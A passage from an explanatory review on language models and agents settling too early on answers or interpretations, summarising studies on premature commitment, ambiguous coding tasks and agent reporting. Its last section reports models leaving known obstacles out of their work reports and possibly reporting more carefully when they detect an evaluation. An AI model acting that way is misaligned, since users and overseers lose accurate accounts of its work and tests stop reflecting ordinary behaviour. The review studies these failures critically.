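So a model can be confident early without being committed, which makes premature closure harder to catch as it happens. On the comparison task, where the model changed its preference less often, the same rule was right 95% of the time. In the stricter repeat, rules tuned to each task correctly predicted the eventual verdict in 89.5% to 100% of held-out cases. But each rule applied only after the model had reached a certain point in its reply, between 35% and 75% of the way through. That point is easy to locate when all replies follow the same template, but much harder to locate in open-ended reasoning, where the length of the reply isn't known in advance.

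### Settling on one reading

A model can also settle too early on what a question means. *From Imperfective Paradox to Moorean Absurdity* (Jhang, November 2026) tested this on Qwen3 8B with sentences whose meaning depends on which standard the reader applies.

Some of the sentences described an activity in progress. If Anna was swimming, for example, then Anna swam, even if she had planned to go further. The model got all 80 of these items right when it answered directly, but only 7 when it reasoned first, answering "unknown" to the other 73. Jhang interprets this as the model settling on a stricter question while reasoning, such as whether Anna finished her swim, and answering that instead. A benchmark that gives credit for "unknown" could count these errors as caution.

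Other sentences resembled "The bridge is safe, but I don't believe it is", which sounds contradictory but makes sense if the first half reports an official inspection and the second half gives the speaker's own opinion. When the model reasoned first, it rejected all 80 of these sentences as incoherent. It accepted 69 of 80 when the sentence spelled out the two standards.

Jhang's remedy is to ask the model for five estimates in a single reply, each with a weight, and take their plain average. Among descriptions that don't say anyone completed the task, the share that the model rated at least 95% likely to have been completed fell from 26.3% to 1.3%. This is weak evidence for the remedy, because an average reaches 95% only if nearly all five estimates are extreme.

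The bridge sentences are a better test because their ratings should go up. The control group is a set of true contradictions, whose ratings should stay low. The table shows the model's coherence ratings for each kind, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ranges allow for replies without usable numbers.

| Added instruction | Two standards, one estimate | Contradictions, one estimate | Two standards, average of five | Contradictions, average of five |
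|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 15 | 31–46 | 29–33 |
| Reason step by step | 20 | 11 | 37 | 26 |
| Consider that two standards may apply | 49 | 38 | 47 | 35 |
| Paraphrase in context | 70 | 2 | 56–59 | 22–23 |

Compared with step-by-step reasoning alone, adding a request for five estimates raised the rating of the two-standard sentences by 17 points, while adding the instruction about two standards raised it by 29 with just one estimate. Combining them gave no further gain. Both changes also raised the ratings of true contradictions, so the gap between the two kinds of sentence stayed at 9 to 11 points. The changes seem mainly to have made the model less confident.

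The paraphrase instruction separated the two kinds far better. It produced a gap of 68 points when the model was asked for a single estimate, and roughly half that when it was asked for five. For these sentences, having the model work out what the speaker might mean helped more than having it produce more numbers.

Results on other models were mixed. Combining the two-standard instruction with five estimates raised GPT-4o-mini's rating by 47 points, compared with 27 for Qwen. It raised Gemma 31B's by 11, which could be chance, and lowered the ratings of two Nemotron models by about 20. Jhang compares only prompts and outputs, and says it remains a hypothesis that a model internally locks in to one reading.

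### Agents whose runs converge

Settling early is riskier for an agent that searches the web or edits files, because each step builds on the ones before. The agent's earlier actions stay in its context, as a chatbot's earlier answers do in a long conversation.

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (June 2026), Mehta and Datta looked for signs of settling inside the model. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions, many of which needed several searches. At the fourth step of each run, they recorded the model's hidden state (its internal activations at that point). They then measured how similar these states were across the ten runs of each question.

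Questions with more similar states also had runs of more similar length. The correlation between similarity and variation in length was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the differences between questions in how much run length varied. The correlation was −0.65 for Qwen2.5 72B on the same questions, and −0.83 for Llama on a set of yes-or-no questions.

Most of this has a simple explanation, which Mehta and Datta tested. Runs that find the same documents will have similar hidden states, because the model is reading the same text, and will probably behave alike afterward. The overlap in what the runs had read predicted variation better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. After controlling for that overlap, they found that the hidden states added nothing significant. The original correlation also came entirely from the easier questions (−0.57) and was close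 to zero on the hard ones (−0.02), where a warning would be most useful.

The hidden states also did not separate right answers from wrong ones. On 62 questions, Llama was right in at least eight runs out of ten. On another 21, it was nearly always wrong but kept giving the same answer. The average similarity was 0.90 in the first group and 0.93 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Runs in the second group varied about twice as much in length, but a user who saw ten matching answers could not have known they were wrong.

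The measure therefore detects stability, not prematurity, despite the paper's title. Ten runs may agree at step four because the agent has ignored other possibilities or because it has already found the right document. To show that it settled too soon, researchers would have to give it evidence that should change its conclusion and check whether the conclusion changed. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that they never observed an agent rejecting a correction in their experiments.

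They also told the agent, at step three, to commit to a strategy before continuing. For comparison, they included a neutral message of the same length, in case any extra text had an effect.

| Message at step three | Variation in run length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral message | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

Runs with the instruction were 28% less variable than runs with the neutral message. They were also 15% less variable than runs with no message, but that difference could have been chance. Accuracy didn't improve. The researchers advise against using the instruction in practice because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation, even though an agent that reliably follows one plan may look more dependable.

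Their method may still help identify questions that need more searches or a human check. A simple classifier could predict which questions would produce variable behaviour from the first few steps of just three runs, with an AUROC of 0.81. Stable runs would still need a separate test of whether they were right.

### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Sometimes the agent lacks information that only the user can supply. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests this using problem reports from the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with details the agent needs left out. It separately assesses whether the agent notices that something is missing, asks a useful question about it, and makes good use of the reply.

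When agents could ask a user questions, their performance on the incomplete tasks improved by up to 74% compared with working alone. This is a relative gain, so an agent that fixed 20% of the problems alone, for example, would fix about 35% with the maximum improvement. The missing details therefore mattered, and agents could recover some of them by asking. The result doesn't show that agents would ask without encouragement, so it is useful to test separately whether they notice that details are missing. The tasks also come from public software projects, so a model trained on the original reports might fill in the missing details from memory. That would make guessing without asking look safer than it is on a company's private code.

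An agent has better alternatives to asking than a chatbot does, because it can often find the missing detail by reading the code or running a test. A question is most useful when the agent can't find the answer itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. That is the right policy, but this is a developer's description of its own product, and showing how well the model follows the policy would require a test like *Ambig-SWE*.

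### Obstacles missing from the final report

An agent may notice a problem but leave it out of its report. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that, in two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They did about as well as the older model on most of the company's other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

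Leaving a known obstacle out of a report differs from settling early on an answer. According to the models' system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". They had identified the obstacles, much as the reasoning model s1.1 noted that the ladder's length was missing and then answered anyway. The effect on the user is similar to that of settling early. If an agent can't find last quarter's sales file and fills the gap with an estimate, the finished spreadsheet looks complete, and the user has no reason to check the estimated figure.

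OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions, so the models can report obstacles when told to. Other products built on the same models may not include such instructions.

The test results may also understate the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated, and a model that recognises a test may report more carefully than it does in ordinary work. Comparing the agent's final report with the log of what it did would be a more direct check, since the log records a failed attempt to open a file whether or not the agent mentions it.
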